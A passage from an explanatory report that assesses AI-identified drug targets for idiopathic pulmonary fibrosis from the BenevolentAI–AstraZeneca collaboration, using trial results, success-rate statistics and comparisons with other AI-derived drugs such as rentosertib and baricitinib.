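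The merger with Osaka Holdings should not have cancelled AstraZeneca's obligations. Any contract the listed company held passed to Osaka Holdings. But the 2019 agreement is older than the merger with Odyssey, so one of BenevolentAI's British subsidiaries probably signed it. If so, that subsidiary kept the contract and only its parent company changed.

The March 2025 notice does not show how BenevolentAI has fared since, or whether it was still in business in 2026. As a private company, BenevolentAI no longer has to publish the price-sensitive news that stock-market rules require. AstraZeneca could have paid a further milestone for the third IPF target, or abandoned the project, without BenevolentAI having to announce it.

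## From a selected target to an approved drug

If AstraZeneca continued the third IPF project after October 2022, its chemists first had to find a molecule that acts on the target. Chemists usually test a large collection of compounds against the protein, or design compounds to fit a known pocket in its surface. If the protein has no suitable pocket, the project stops unless the company tries another type of drug, such as an antibody.

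Chemists next make variants of the best compounds, often hundreds of them. A change that improves one property tends to worsen another. A compound that binds tightly may barely dissolve, or the liver may break it down too quickly. Many projects end because no compound is good enough in every respect.

The company then gives its drug candidate to animals, normally of two species, at doses well above those it plans for people. If the compound itself causes harm, a different one may avoid the problem, but harm that comes from blocking the target is likely to occur with every drug that blocks it.

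Trials in people have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dosing, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests the drug in patients and provides the first real evidence of whether it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. In IPF, this normally takes a year. A regulator then reviews the results.

Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) point out in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that a badly chosen target often goes unnoticed until Phase 2. The compound may be well made and safe but do nothing for patients because the protein does not drive the disease. Animal tests give little warning of this in IPF, since the scars that bleomycin causes in mice tend to heal by themselves.

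### The odds for one target and for three

The table multiplies industry-wide average success rates. The first four are estimates from *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul and colleagues, 2010). The last four come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors*, an analysis of the years 2011 to 2020 by the American trade association BIO and two data companies.

| Stage | Projects that pass | Chance of passing this and all earlier stages |
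|---|---|---|
| Finding compounds that act on the target | 80% | 80% |
| Choosing a promising series of compounds | 75% | 60% |
| Improving them into a drug candidate | 85% | 51% |
| Laboratory and animal safety studies | 69% | 35% |
| Phase 1 | 52% | 18% |
| Phase 2 | 28.9% | 5.3% |
| Phase 3 | 57.8% | 3.1% |
| Regulatory review | 90.6% | 2.8% |

A newly selected target therefore has about a 1 in 36 chance of leading to an approved drug. The last four rates multiply to 7.9%, which is consistent with the statement in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* (Mansour and Sukkarieh, 2026) that fewer than 10% of drugs entering Phase 1 reach the market. The early rates are older and less certain, and none of the eight is specific to IPF or to targets that software proposed.

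If each of AstraZeneca's three IPF targets has a probability p of success and the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)³ = 1 − 0.972³ ≈ 8%

The three targets are unlikely to succeed or fail independently, because they came from the same collaboration and probably from much of the same data and the same kinds of laboratory test. If those tests respond to something that does not matter in patients, all three projects could fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the approach is sound, and that each target has a 28% chance of success if it is and no chance if it is not. Each target still has a 2.8% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 6%. If the three always succeed or fail together, it falls to 2.8%.

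Business decisions also connect the projects. If one produces a good drug, AstraZeneca might drop the others to avoid competing with itself, or it might invest more in all of them.

Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that a drug programme with human genetic support is 2.6 times as likely to get from early trials to the market as one without. The advantage was greatest in Phases 2 and 3, where the choice of target matters most. If one programme in ten has genetic support and the average success rate is 7.9%, the rate is about 18% for programmes with support and 7% for those without.

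With the same early-stage rates, a genetically supported target would have about a 6% chance of leading to an approved drug. Three such targets would have a little over a 1 in 6 chance of producing at least one approved drug. The companies have not disclosed whether the third IPF target has genetic support.

### IPF treatment in late 2026

In October 2022 doctors had two approved drugs for IPF, pirfenidone and nintedanib. The US regulator, the FDA, approved nerandomilast on 7 October 2025 (Pulmonary Fibrosis Foundation, *FDA approves nerandomilast for Progressive Pulmonary Fibrosis*, 2025), and called it the first new treatment for the disease in more than 10 years. Britain's regulator has also approved the drug (Everson, *Boehringer Ingelheim’s Jascayd approved by MHRA for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, July 2026).

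All three drugs slow the disease but do not stop or reverse it. Trials measure its progression mainly by forced vital capacity (FVC), the volume of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Patients on placebo in the nerandomilast approval data lost 170 mL of FVC in a year, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Nintedanib reduced the annual loss by 94 mL in one main trial and 125 mL in the other, according to the review *Disease Mechanisms and Therapeutic Advances in Idiopathic and Progressive Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

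A fourth drug, treprostinil, may arrive in 2027. It is an inhaled drug already used for high blood pressure in the lungs. In two Phase 3 trials totaling almost 1,200 patients, those taking it had an average advantage of 111.8 mL over placebo after a year. The FDA expects to finish its review in late April 2027, according to *FDA Accepts Inhaled Treprostinil sNDA for IPF* (McCrear, 2026).

Better treatment makes a later drug harder to develop. Many patients in a new trial will already take one of the approved drugs, so the new drug has to show an added benefit. Drugs can also interfere with each other. For example, the FDA allows doctors to reduce the nerandomilast dose from 18 mg to 9 mg if a patient can't tolerate it, but not if the patient also takes pirfenidone.

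### Why IPF trials are difficult

IPF progresses at very different speeds in different people. In November 2026 Rein Therapeutics published early results for 24 patients in a Phase 2 trial of its inhaled drug LTI-03. After 12 weeks, 8 had a higher FVC than at the start, 11 had lost up to 5.7% and 5 had lost more, according to *Inhaled LTI-03 for IPF* (McCrear, 2026). The trial was still blinded, so some of the 8 who improved may have been taking a placebo.

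This variation determines how many patients a trial needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual statistical threshold, each group needs about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD ÷ difference)²

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* covers 196 patients in three groups. If the groups were about equal in size, the uncertainty in the placebo result implies an SD of roughly 270 mL over a year. A trial would then need about 115 patients per group to detect a difference of 100 mL, and about 320 to detect 60 mL.

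An approved drug can fail to show a statistically significant benefit in a smaller trial. *Deupirfenidone compared with pirfenidone and placebo in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (ELEVATE-IPF)* describes a Phase 2b trial in which 63 patients took ordinary pirfenidone and 65 took a placebo. ConsultantLive reports that pirfenidone had an advantage of 60.9 mL over placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from −18.3 to 140.0 mL. This interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, includes zero, so the trial alone could not show that pirfenidone works, although larger trials had done so.

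FVC is also an imperfect measure because the result depends on how hard the patient blows. The usual test standards allow two attempts to differ by up to 150 mL, which is more than the loss that most IPF drugs prevent in a year. Averaging over hundreds of patients removes much of this noise, but averaging over 20 patients per group doesn't do so reliably.

Breathing out more air in a breathing test (a higher FVC) does not necessarily mean living longer, either. In its main trial, with 1,177 patients, nerandomilast had no effect on the combined risk of a sudden worsening of the disease, a hospital stay for breathing problems, or death. Fewer patients died on the higher dose, but the difference could have been due to chance. The review *Efficacy and Safety of Inhaled Treprostinil in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* found less clinical worsening with treprostinil but no established effect on mortality.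 Companies still use FVC because a trial large enough to measure deaths would be much longer and more expensive.

Short trials can give misleading results. Pamufetinib blocks several kinases, which are enzymes that control other proteins by attaching phosphate to them. In a 26-week trial of patients with worsening lung fibrosis, including IPF, the higher dose limited the loss of FVC until week 10. But by week 26, patients on that dose had lost an estimated 157.8 mL, compared with 96.0 mL on the lower dose and 63.6 mL in the control group, according to *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype*.

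A 10-week trial would have made the drug look promising. According to HCPLive (2026), the investigators partly blamed the drug's activity against unintended kinases. Serious adverse events affected 27.8% of patients on the higher dose and 15.0% of the control group.

### Admilparant's mixed result

In October 2026 the American drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb announced the result of a Phase 3 trial of admilparant. The drug blocks LPA1, a receptor that the company links to faulty repair of the lung lining and to the activation of fibroblasts. The trial randomly assigned about 1,255 adults with IPF to 60 mg, 120 mg or a placebo, twice a day for at least 52 weeks. The 60 mg dose significantly reduced the loss of FVC compared with placebo. The 120 mg dose also slowed the loss, but not by a statistically significant amount (Johnson, 2026, *ALOFT-IPF*).

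The company did not disclose the size of either effect. An analyst quoted in *Bristol Myers dips on ‘confounding’ lung drug results* (Gardner, 2026) said the failure of the higher dose "requires further explanation".

Chance is one plausible explanation. If both doses worked equally well, each had an 80% chance of reaching significance, and the two comparisons were independent, exactly one would succeed in 32% of trials. The real figure would be somewhat lower because both doses share a placebo group. The explanation could also be biological. For example, the higher dose might have an unwanted effect that cancels some of the benefit. Patients stopping treatment because of side effects is a less likely cause, since Bristol Myers Squibb reported that few did so at either dose.

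The earlier 26-week Phase 2 trial, in 278 patients with IPF, also left some doubt. FVC, as a percentage of the value expected for a healthy person, fell by 2.7 points on placebo, 2.8 on 30 mg and 1.2 on 60 mg, according to CHEST Physician. The 60 mg dose had an advantage of 1.4 points, with a confidence interval from −0.1 to 3.0. Bristol Myers Squibb has called this a 62% reduction in decline, which makes the result sound much more certain than it was. The company's decision to continue with 60 mg now looks right, but a developer that had tested only 30 mg might have abandoned a useful target.

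### How Insilico Medicine chose TNIK

Rentosertib is the most advanced drug for an IPF target that AI identified. Insilico Medicine developed it to block TNIK, a kinase already known from cancer research. The company used its own software and had no part in the AstraZeneca collaboration.

According to Ren and colleagues, the company's target-finding software, PandaOmics, ranked the genes using tissue measurements from IPF patients, networks of interacting genes, and text from papers, clinical trials and grant applications. The network methods corrected for genes with many recorded connections. The software also used trends in the text to estimate which targets would attract future interest.

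The team then kept only kinases that a small molecule could probably block and that counted as novel targets. Humans have about 500 kinases, so the kinase filter alone excluded about 97% of genes. TNIK came first among the five leading candidates. The software therefore ranked it first among little-studied kinases, which is a much narrower achievement than picking it from the whole genome.

The choice made biological sense. Earlier research had linked TNIK to several pathways that promote scarring, including TGF-β, and data from individual cells showed that the gene was more active in myofibroblasts from IPF lungs than in those from healthy lungs. Nobody had studied TNIK as a treatment target for IPF, but other researchers had already made compounds against it and published its structure.

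Insilico Medicine used a second program, Chemistry42, to design molecules for the pocket where TNIK binds ATP, the source of the phosphate that TNIK attaches to other proteins. The first compounds bound well but broke down quickly in liver preparations, interfered with liver enzymes that process other drugs, and hardly dissolved in water. Chemists improved these properties and arrived at rentosertib about 18 months after the search for a target began.

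The finished compound, rentosertib, inhibits other kinases besides TNIK. It halved TNIK's activity at 31 nanomolar, a lower concentration than it needed for any other kinase tested. But it halved the activity of several others, including a receptor for TGF-β, at higher concentrations still below 1,000 nanomolar. If rentosertib helps patients, some of the benefit may come from blocking that receptor. In one experiment, silencing the TNIK gene in a line of lung cancer cells also changed several markers of scarring, which suggests that TNIK itself plays a role. Whether the benefit comes from TNIK matters for judging the software.

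### What rentosertib's Phase 2a trial found

After a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico Medicine tested rentosertib in 71 IPF patients at 21 sites in China, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. Patients took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo for 12 weeks, with about 18 people in each group. They could continue their existing IPF drugs, and the trial mainly tested safety, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

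The full results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. FVC rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group (95% CI 10.9 to 185.9 mL) and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group (95% CI −116.1 to 75.6 mL). The average gain is striking because the approved drugs for this disease only slow the loss of FVC.

Mansour and Sukkarieh describe the 98.4 mL as a statistically significant improvement over placebo, but it is the change since the start of the trial. The difference between the two groups is 98.4 + 20.3 = 118.7 mL. Its uncertainty can be estimated from the two published intervals, which extend about 87.5 mL and 95.9 mL on either side of their averages:

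√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 mL

This gives an interval for the difference of roughly −11 to 249 mL. The data are only just consistent with a drug that has no effect, or with one twice as good as any approved treatment. Rentosertib probably has some benefit, especially given that the improvement grew with the dose, but the trial was too small to measure it.

A few unusual measurements could also have changed the result. According to Kasianov (2025), the team also analyzed the data without two patients whose starting FVC was inconsistent. In a group of 18, a 300 mL error in one patient's starting value moves the average by about 17 mL. The trial's short duration is a bigger concern, because pamufetinib's early advantage lasted about as long as this whole trial.

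Xu Zuojun of Peking Union Medical College Hospital led the study, and the hospital's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* described rentosertib's safety as favourable. The side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium. Liver problems need particular attention in a larger trial because nintedanib and pirfenidone can also harm the liver, and many patients would take rentosertib with one of them.

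### The Phase 3 trial of rentosertib

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and give them either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, without patients or doctors knowing which. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026) that the main measure is the annual rate of FVC decline, followed by the time until a patient's disease first progresses.

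If the company divides the patients equally, the earlier formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 85 mL. The trial should therefore succeed if the real effect is close to the Phase 2a estimate and lasts a year. It could easily miss a smaller effect, even one that would be useful to patients.

On average, a drug starting Phase 3 has about a 52% chance of approval. Rentosertib's chance is probably somewhat lower, because its Phase 2a trial was small and short. Xu expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Approval outside China may require trials in other countries, and the company has planned a separate 60-patient Phase 2a trial in the United States.

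### AstraZeneca's own IPF drug in trials

*Four Major Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Advances From 2026* (McCrear, 2026) lists AZD8965, an AstraZeneca drug for IPF, among the treatments in clinical trials in June. AstraZeneca's record of the Phase 2b trial, *A Phase IIb Study to Evaluate the Efficacy, Safety, and Tolerability*, plans for 359 patients aged 40 or over, who will receive a low, medium or high dose, or a placebo. Testing three doses makes sense after admilparant, whose results would have looked very different if its developer had tested only one.

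The trial record does not mention BenevolentAI or name the protein that AZD8965 acts on. No known statement from either company connects the drug with any of the three IPF targets.

The dates also make a connection with the third target unlikely. AstraZeneca would have had to go from having only a target in October 2022 to planning a Phase 2b trial by June 2026. At the pace of BenevolentAI's own drug BEN-8744, the project would not have reached its first human trial by then.

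## Judging what the AI contributed

Without trial results for any of the three IPF targets, the case for BenevolentAI's software rests on the selections themselves, which the company called "repeated validation" of its platform. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The target came from the platform.
2. AstraZeneca's scientists would not have found it as soon without the platform.
3. AstraZeneca's tests were hard to pass.
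4. The targets that AstraZeneca selects are more likely than others to help patients.

### Where the target came from

BenevolentAI said that the teams had discovered both October targets "using the Benevolent Platform". This is probably true, but it could mean that a model ranked the gene near the top of a list, or that a biologist had the idea and searched the knowledge graph for support. According to the announcement, scientists from both companies worked side by side with the platform to "frame and test hypotheses", which fits either version.

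BenevolentAI could fairly reply that the distinction hardly matters, because a tool is useful if it leads a biologist to a good idea. But the selections would then validate the software only as used by a particular team, and another team might get worse results from it.

The claim that AstraZeneca would have taken longer without BenevolentAI has the least support. AstraZeneca could also have found a new target through its own genetic study, knowledge graph or CRISPR screens. Its scientists could plausibly have identified SRF, the collaboration's named IPF target, on their own, because biologists already knew of SRF's role in scar-forming cells.

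The best evidence that BenevolentAI found targets AstraZeneca would have missed is that AstraZeneca extended the work to heart failure and lupus in January 2022, after it had selected two targets from the original agreement. It would have had little reason to pay for more if it expected to find the same targets anyway. But a large company may want extra ideas even if it thinks its own scientists might have had them. A dated list of the genes AstraZeneca's teams were already considering for IPF would help settle the question. If the third target was on that list, the software at most raised its priority.

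### What AstraZeneca's choice says about the target

It is unknown how hard AstraZeneca's tests were for this target to pass. For SRF, three different methods gave the same answer, which is a demanding standard. But all three of Standigm's genes passed an easy test, an experiment built around the process used to choose them. AstraZeneca's scientists had helped find the candidates, so they were not neutral judges, although the cost of a project gave the company a reason to be strict.

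Nobody knows yet whether AstraZeneca's selection of a target predicts success in patients. In BenevolentAI's published research, Rosalind's scores had not distinguished targets that succeeded in trials from those that failed. That research did not support the company's statement in the October announcement that it could deliver drugs "with a higher probability of clinical success" than traditional methods.

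A reasonable defence is that no company can wait ten years for feedback, and an experienced drug maker's judgement is one of the few early signs available. But even the final results for all seven targets from the collaboration may be little help in judging the platform. If each target independently has the average 2.8% chance of leading to an approved drug, there is an 82% chance that all seven fail. If the platform doubled each target's chance, there would still be a 67% chance that all seven fail.

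### What a fair comparison needs

AstraZeneca could measure the software's contribution by comparing its candidates with genes chosen in other ways. The platform and the company's own biologists would each supply a list of candidates for IPF, and a computer would draw a third list at random from genes active in the lung. A coordinator would merge the lists and summarise the evidence for each gene in the same format, without naming its source. A laboratory would run identical tests on every gene, and a committee would decide which ones deserve a project before learning where they came from.

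The random genes would show how often the tests give false positives. Hiding the source of each gene matters because both companies wanted the collaboration to succeed, which can affect how people read a borderline result. The blinding would not be perfect, since a lung biologist could guess that a well-known fibrosis gene came from a colleague.

If 10% of the platform's genes and 5% of the biologists' genes would pass, each list would need about 430 genes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 10% and 2%, about 135 genes per list would be enough. AstraZeneca's CRISPR system could test that many genes in a first experiment in cells, but tests in lung slices or mice could not be so large.

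The comparison also has to cover time and money. BenevolentAI earned about £32 million from the collaboration up to mid-2024, or roughly £4.6 million for each of the seven selected targets. AstraZeneca's own staff and laboratories cost extra. Whether this was good value depends on what AstraZeneca spends on the targets it finds itself, which it has not disclosed.

Software can save money even if it doesn't find better targets. Szalay, writing for the OECD, estimates that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step of drug discovery would halve the cost of a project. But in the earliest phases, running fewer experiments matters more than failing less often. A platform that led to the same targets after 50 experiments instead of 500 would still be useful.

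### Five selections out of how many?

The table shows how much the meaning of the five selections depends on the undisclosed number of candidates the teams tested. The numbers of candidates in the table are invented, as is the assumption that AstraZeneca selects 5% of the candidates it tests from other sources.

| Candidates tested | Selected | Selection rate | Selections expected at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
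| 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 5 |
| 500 | 5 | 1% | 25 |

If the teams tested 10 candidates from the platform, it did ten times as well as the other sources. Luck would be unlikely to explain that result, because at a 5% selection rate the chance of five or more selections out of 10 is about 1 in 16,000. If they tested 100, the platform did no better than the other sources. If they tested 500, AstraZeneca was one-fifth as likely to select a candidate from the platform as one from elsewhere.

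The testing cost per selected target changes just as much. At £20,000 a test, also an invented figure, it is £40,000 if the teams test 10 candidates and £2 million if they test 500.

The selection rate also depends on AstraZeneca's budget. If the company could afford only five new projects, it would have selected five even if 50 of the 500 candidates had passed every test. The share that passed each laboratory test would therefore be more informative. The teams would also need to settle their list of candidates before seeing the results. Otherwise, because software like Rosalind scores every gene, a company could wait for the results and then decide how far down the ranking its "proposals" went.

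### Baricitinib for COVID-19

BenevolentAI's best-known success is baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug that its scientists proposed for COVID-19 in early 2020. Smith and colleagues describe the search. The scientists added recent coronavirus papers to the knowledge graph, then identified the 556 human proteins most associated with the infection. They mapped 2,286 interactions among these proteins, looked for processes that a drug might disrupt, and revised the network three times. Finally, they searched for approved drugs that might both calm inflammation and hinder the virus.

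Large randomised trials then supported the choice. In ACTT-2, 1,033 hospital patients received the antiviral remdesivir with either baricitinib or a placebo, and baricitinib cut the median recovery time from eight days to seven. In CoV-BARRIER, which had 1,525 patients, 8% of those on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 13% on placebo. However, baricitinib did not significantly reduce the combined risk of death or needing more help with breathing, so the trial missed its main goal.

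The prediction is good evidence for the platform because the scientists made it before the trials and put forward one leading drug. Another team had used a knowledge graph to identify 41 approved drugs as possible COVID-19 treatments, and a list that long has a good chance of containing something that works. It included steroids, which showed some benefit, and hydroxychloroquine, which generally did not.

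But the baricitinib work did not test whether the AI could find new targets, because the drug already existed and doctors knew how it affected inflammation and what side effects to expect. The trials also can't show whether the drug hindered the virus, which was the less obvious part of the idea, or helped only by calming inflammation, as steroids do. The search depended on experts to choose each query and judge the results, so it shows more about what people could do with the graph than about what the software could do alone.

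In September 2024 BenevolentAI said that its platform had contributed to "the only FDA-approved drug derived through AI technologies", presumably meaning baricitinib. BenevolentAI contributed a new use for that drug, but other companies had invented and developed it, and the FDA had approved it for arthritis before the pandemic.

### BEN-2293 and BEN-8744

BEN-2293, an ointment for eczema, came closer to testing target finding. It blocks three receptors, TrkA, TrkB and TrkC, and BenevolentAI hoped this would reduce itching and inflammation. The company went ahead after a small early trial showed what it called a "trend" towards a useful effect, according to Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI, cruel R&D*. Pharmaphorum's *BenevolentAI lead atopic dermatitis drug misses the mark* notes that the next trial was the first test of whether any of the company's own drugs worked.

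In a Phase 2a trial, BenevolentAI (2023) randomly assigned 91 adults with mild to moderate eczema to BEN-2293 (49 people) or a placebo ointment (42 people), applied twice a day for 28 days. The drug was safe, which was the trial's primary measure, but it did not reduce itching or eczema severity significantly more than the placebo.

BenevolentAI drew attention to a further analysis in which BEN-2293 seemed to help people with eczema on a larger area of skin (p = 0.03). Such findings often come from chance, because a company can examine many subgroups. Even if a drug does nothing, ten independent comparisons at the usual threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. BenevolentAI later concluded that the drug was "probably of no significant benefit" over the placebo, in its summary for participants (Health Research Authority, *Safety, Tolerability, PK and Efficacy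 of BEN2293 in mild-moderate AD*).

Skin samples showed good absorption, so the drug probably reached the right place, and the trial more likely failed because blocking these receptors does little for eczema. Endpoints News' *AI tools don't equal guaranteed drug success as BenevolentAI flops dermatitis test* notes that Trk receptors were already familiar targets in cancer. BenevolentAI's idea was to target them in eczema, and the trial is evidence against that idea.

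One failure is only weak evidence against the platform, because about 71% of drugs fail in Phase 2. Even if the platform had doubled the usual pass rate, about 42% of its drugs would still fail at that stage.

BEN-8744 could provide a better test. BenevolentAI (2024) reported that no published data had established a role for the drug's target, PDE10, in ulcerative colitis before the company identified it with its platform. None of the 54 people who took the drug in the Phase 1 trial had a serious side effect, but they were healthy volunteers, so the trial could not show whether the drug treats the disease.

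Earlier PDE10 drugs had caused side effects in the brain. BenevolentAI's chemists designed BEN-8744 to stay mostly out of the brain, and the volunteers had no such problems. This is encouraging evidence about the compound, although only 12 people took repeated doses. A side effect that occurs in one person in ten has a 28% chance of not appearing in a group that small.

The trial could not show whether blocking PDE10 helps people with colitis, because none of the volunteers had the disease. The best evidence came from samples of patients' bowel tissue, in which BEN-8744 reduced the release of inflammatory proteins about as much as steroids and other standard drugs. In September 2024, BenevolentAI was still preparing the drug for longer trials and looking for a partner.

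### Do AI-derived drugs succeed more often?

The most widely cited figures come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues of 75 compounds from companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the pass rates from that analysis. In the table, the confidence intervals are calculated from the underlying counts, and the industry averages are the BIO figures for 2011 to 2020.

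| Phase | Passed | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68–97% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% | 29% |

The high pass rate in Phase 1 is probably not luck, but it is weak evidence of how well AI chooses targets. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, interprets that rate and the ordinary one in Phase 2 as a sign that AI has improved the design of molecules but not yet the choice of targets.

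Even the advantage in Phase 1 may not come from AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that Bender and colleagues argue most of these companies worked on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the outcomes came from the companies' own statements, and that companies apply the label "AI-discovered" inconsistently.

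The ten Phase 2 results are consistent with a success rate anywhere from far below average to more than twice the average. The analysis also included new molecules for known targets, existing drugs with new uses, and vaccines, so the results are not specific to targets found by AI.

The investment-data firm PitchBook is more optimistic, predicting that AI will help "nearly double" success rates for investigational drugs, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. This isn't absurd. If AI raised the Phase 1 pass rate from 52% to 88% and changed nothing else, the chance that a drug entering trials would reach the market would rise from 7.9% to about 13%, though none of that improvement would come from better targets.

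The results of individual drugs also need careful interpretation. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, is the AI-designed drug closest to approval, with an FDA decision due in early 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Nimbus discovered it using physics-based simulations and machine learning. Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, the target of a psoriasis drug that the FDA approved in 2022, so its approval would be a success for molecule design, not target discovery. DSP-1181, another molecule designed with AI, was dropped after Phase 1 despite good safety results. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that business strategy and competition often contribute to such decisions.

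Targets found with AI have produced far too few results to give a success rate. BEN-2293 failed in Phase 2a. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that VRG50635, a candidate for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified using AI, did not get past an early trial. Rentosertib had promising results in a small Phase 2a trial. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the average pass rate would require about 20 Phase 2 results for AI-found targets, while detecting a rise from 29% to 40% would require about 140.

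Venture capitalists have invested more than $40 billion in AI drug companies this decade, yet few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase 2, according to Primack and Rychlewski (2026) in *AI is not yet driving drug development*. This is partly because trials take years. Most drugs now finishing Phase 2 began with software from around 2020 or earlier, so their results cannot show how well targets chosen with the much stronger models of 2026 will do.

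### Questions to ask about an AI-identified target

The number of candidates tested and the results for genes chosen by other means are the most useful facts about a new target, and companies rarely publish either. A reader of any such announcement can ask:

- Does the company name the gene, and does it explain what it means by "novel"?
- Did the software rank the gene highly, or did a scientist have the idea and use the software to support it?
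- How many candidates did the team test, and how many passed?
- How did genes chosen without the software do in the same tests?
- Did altering the gene change the disease in patients' cells or tissue, and did a second method agree?
- Do people born with a different version of the gene have a higher or lower risk of the disease?
- What has the partner committed beyond the announced payment?
- If a drug has reached trials, did they test safety or benefit, and was its target already well known?
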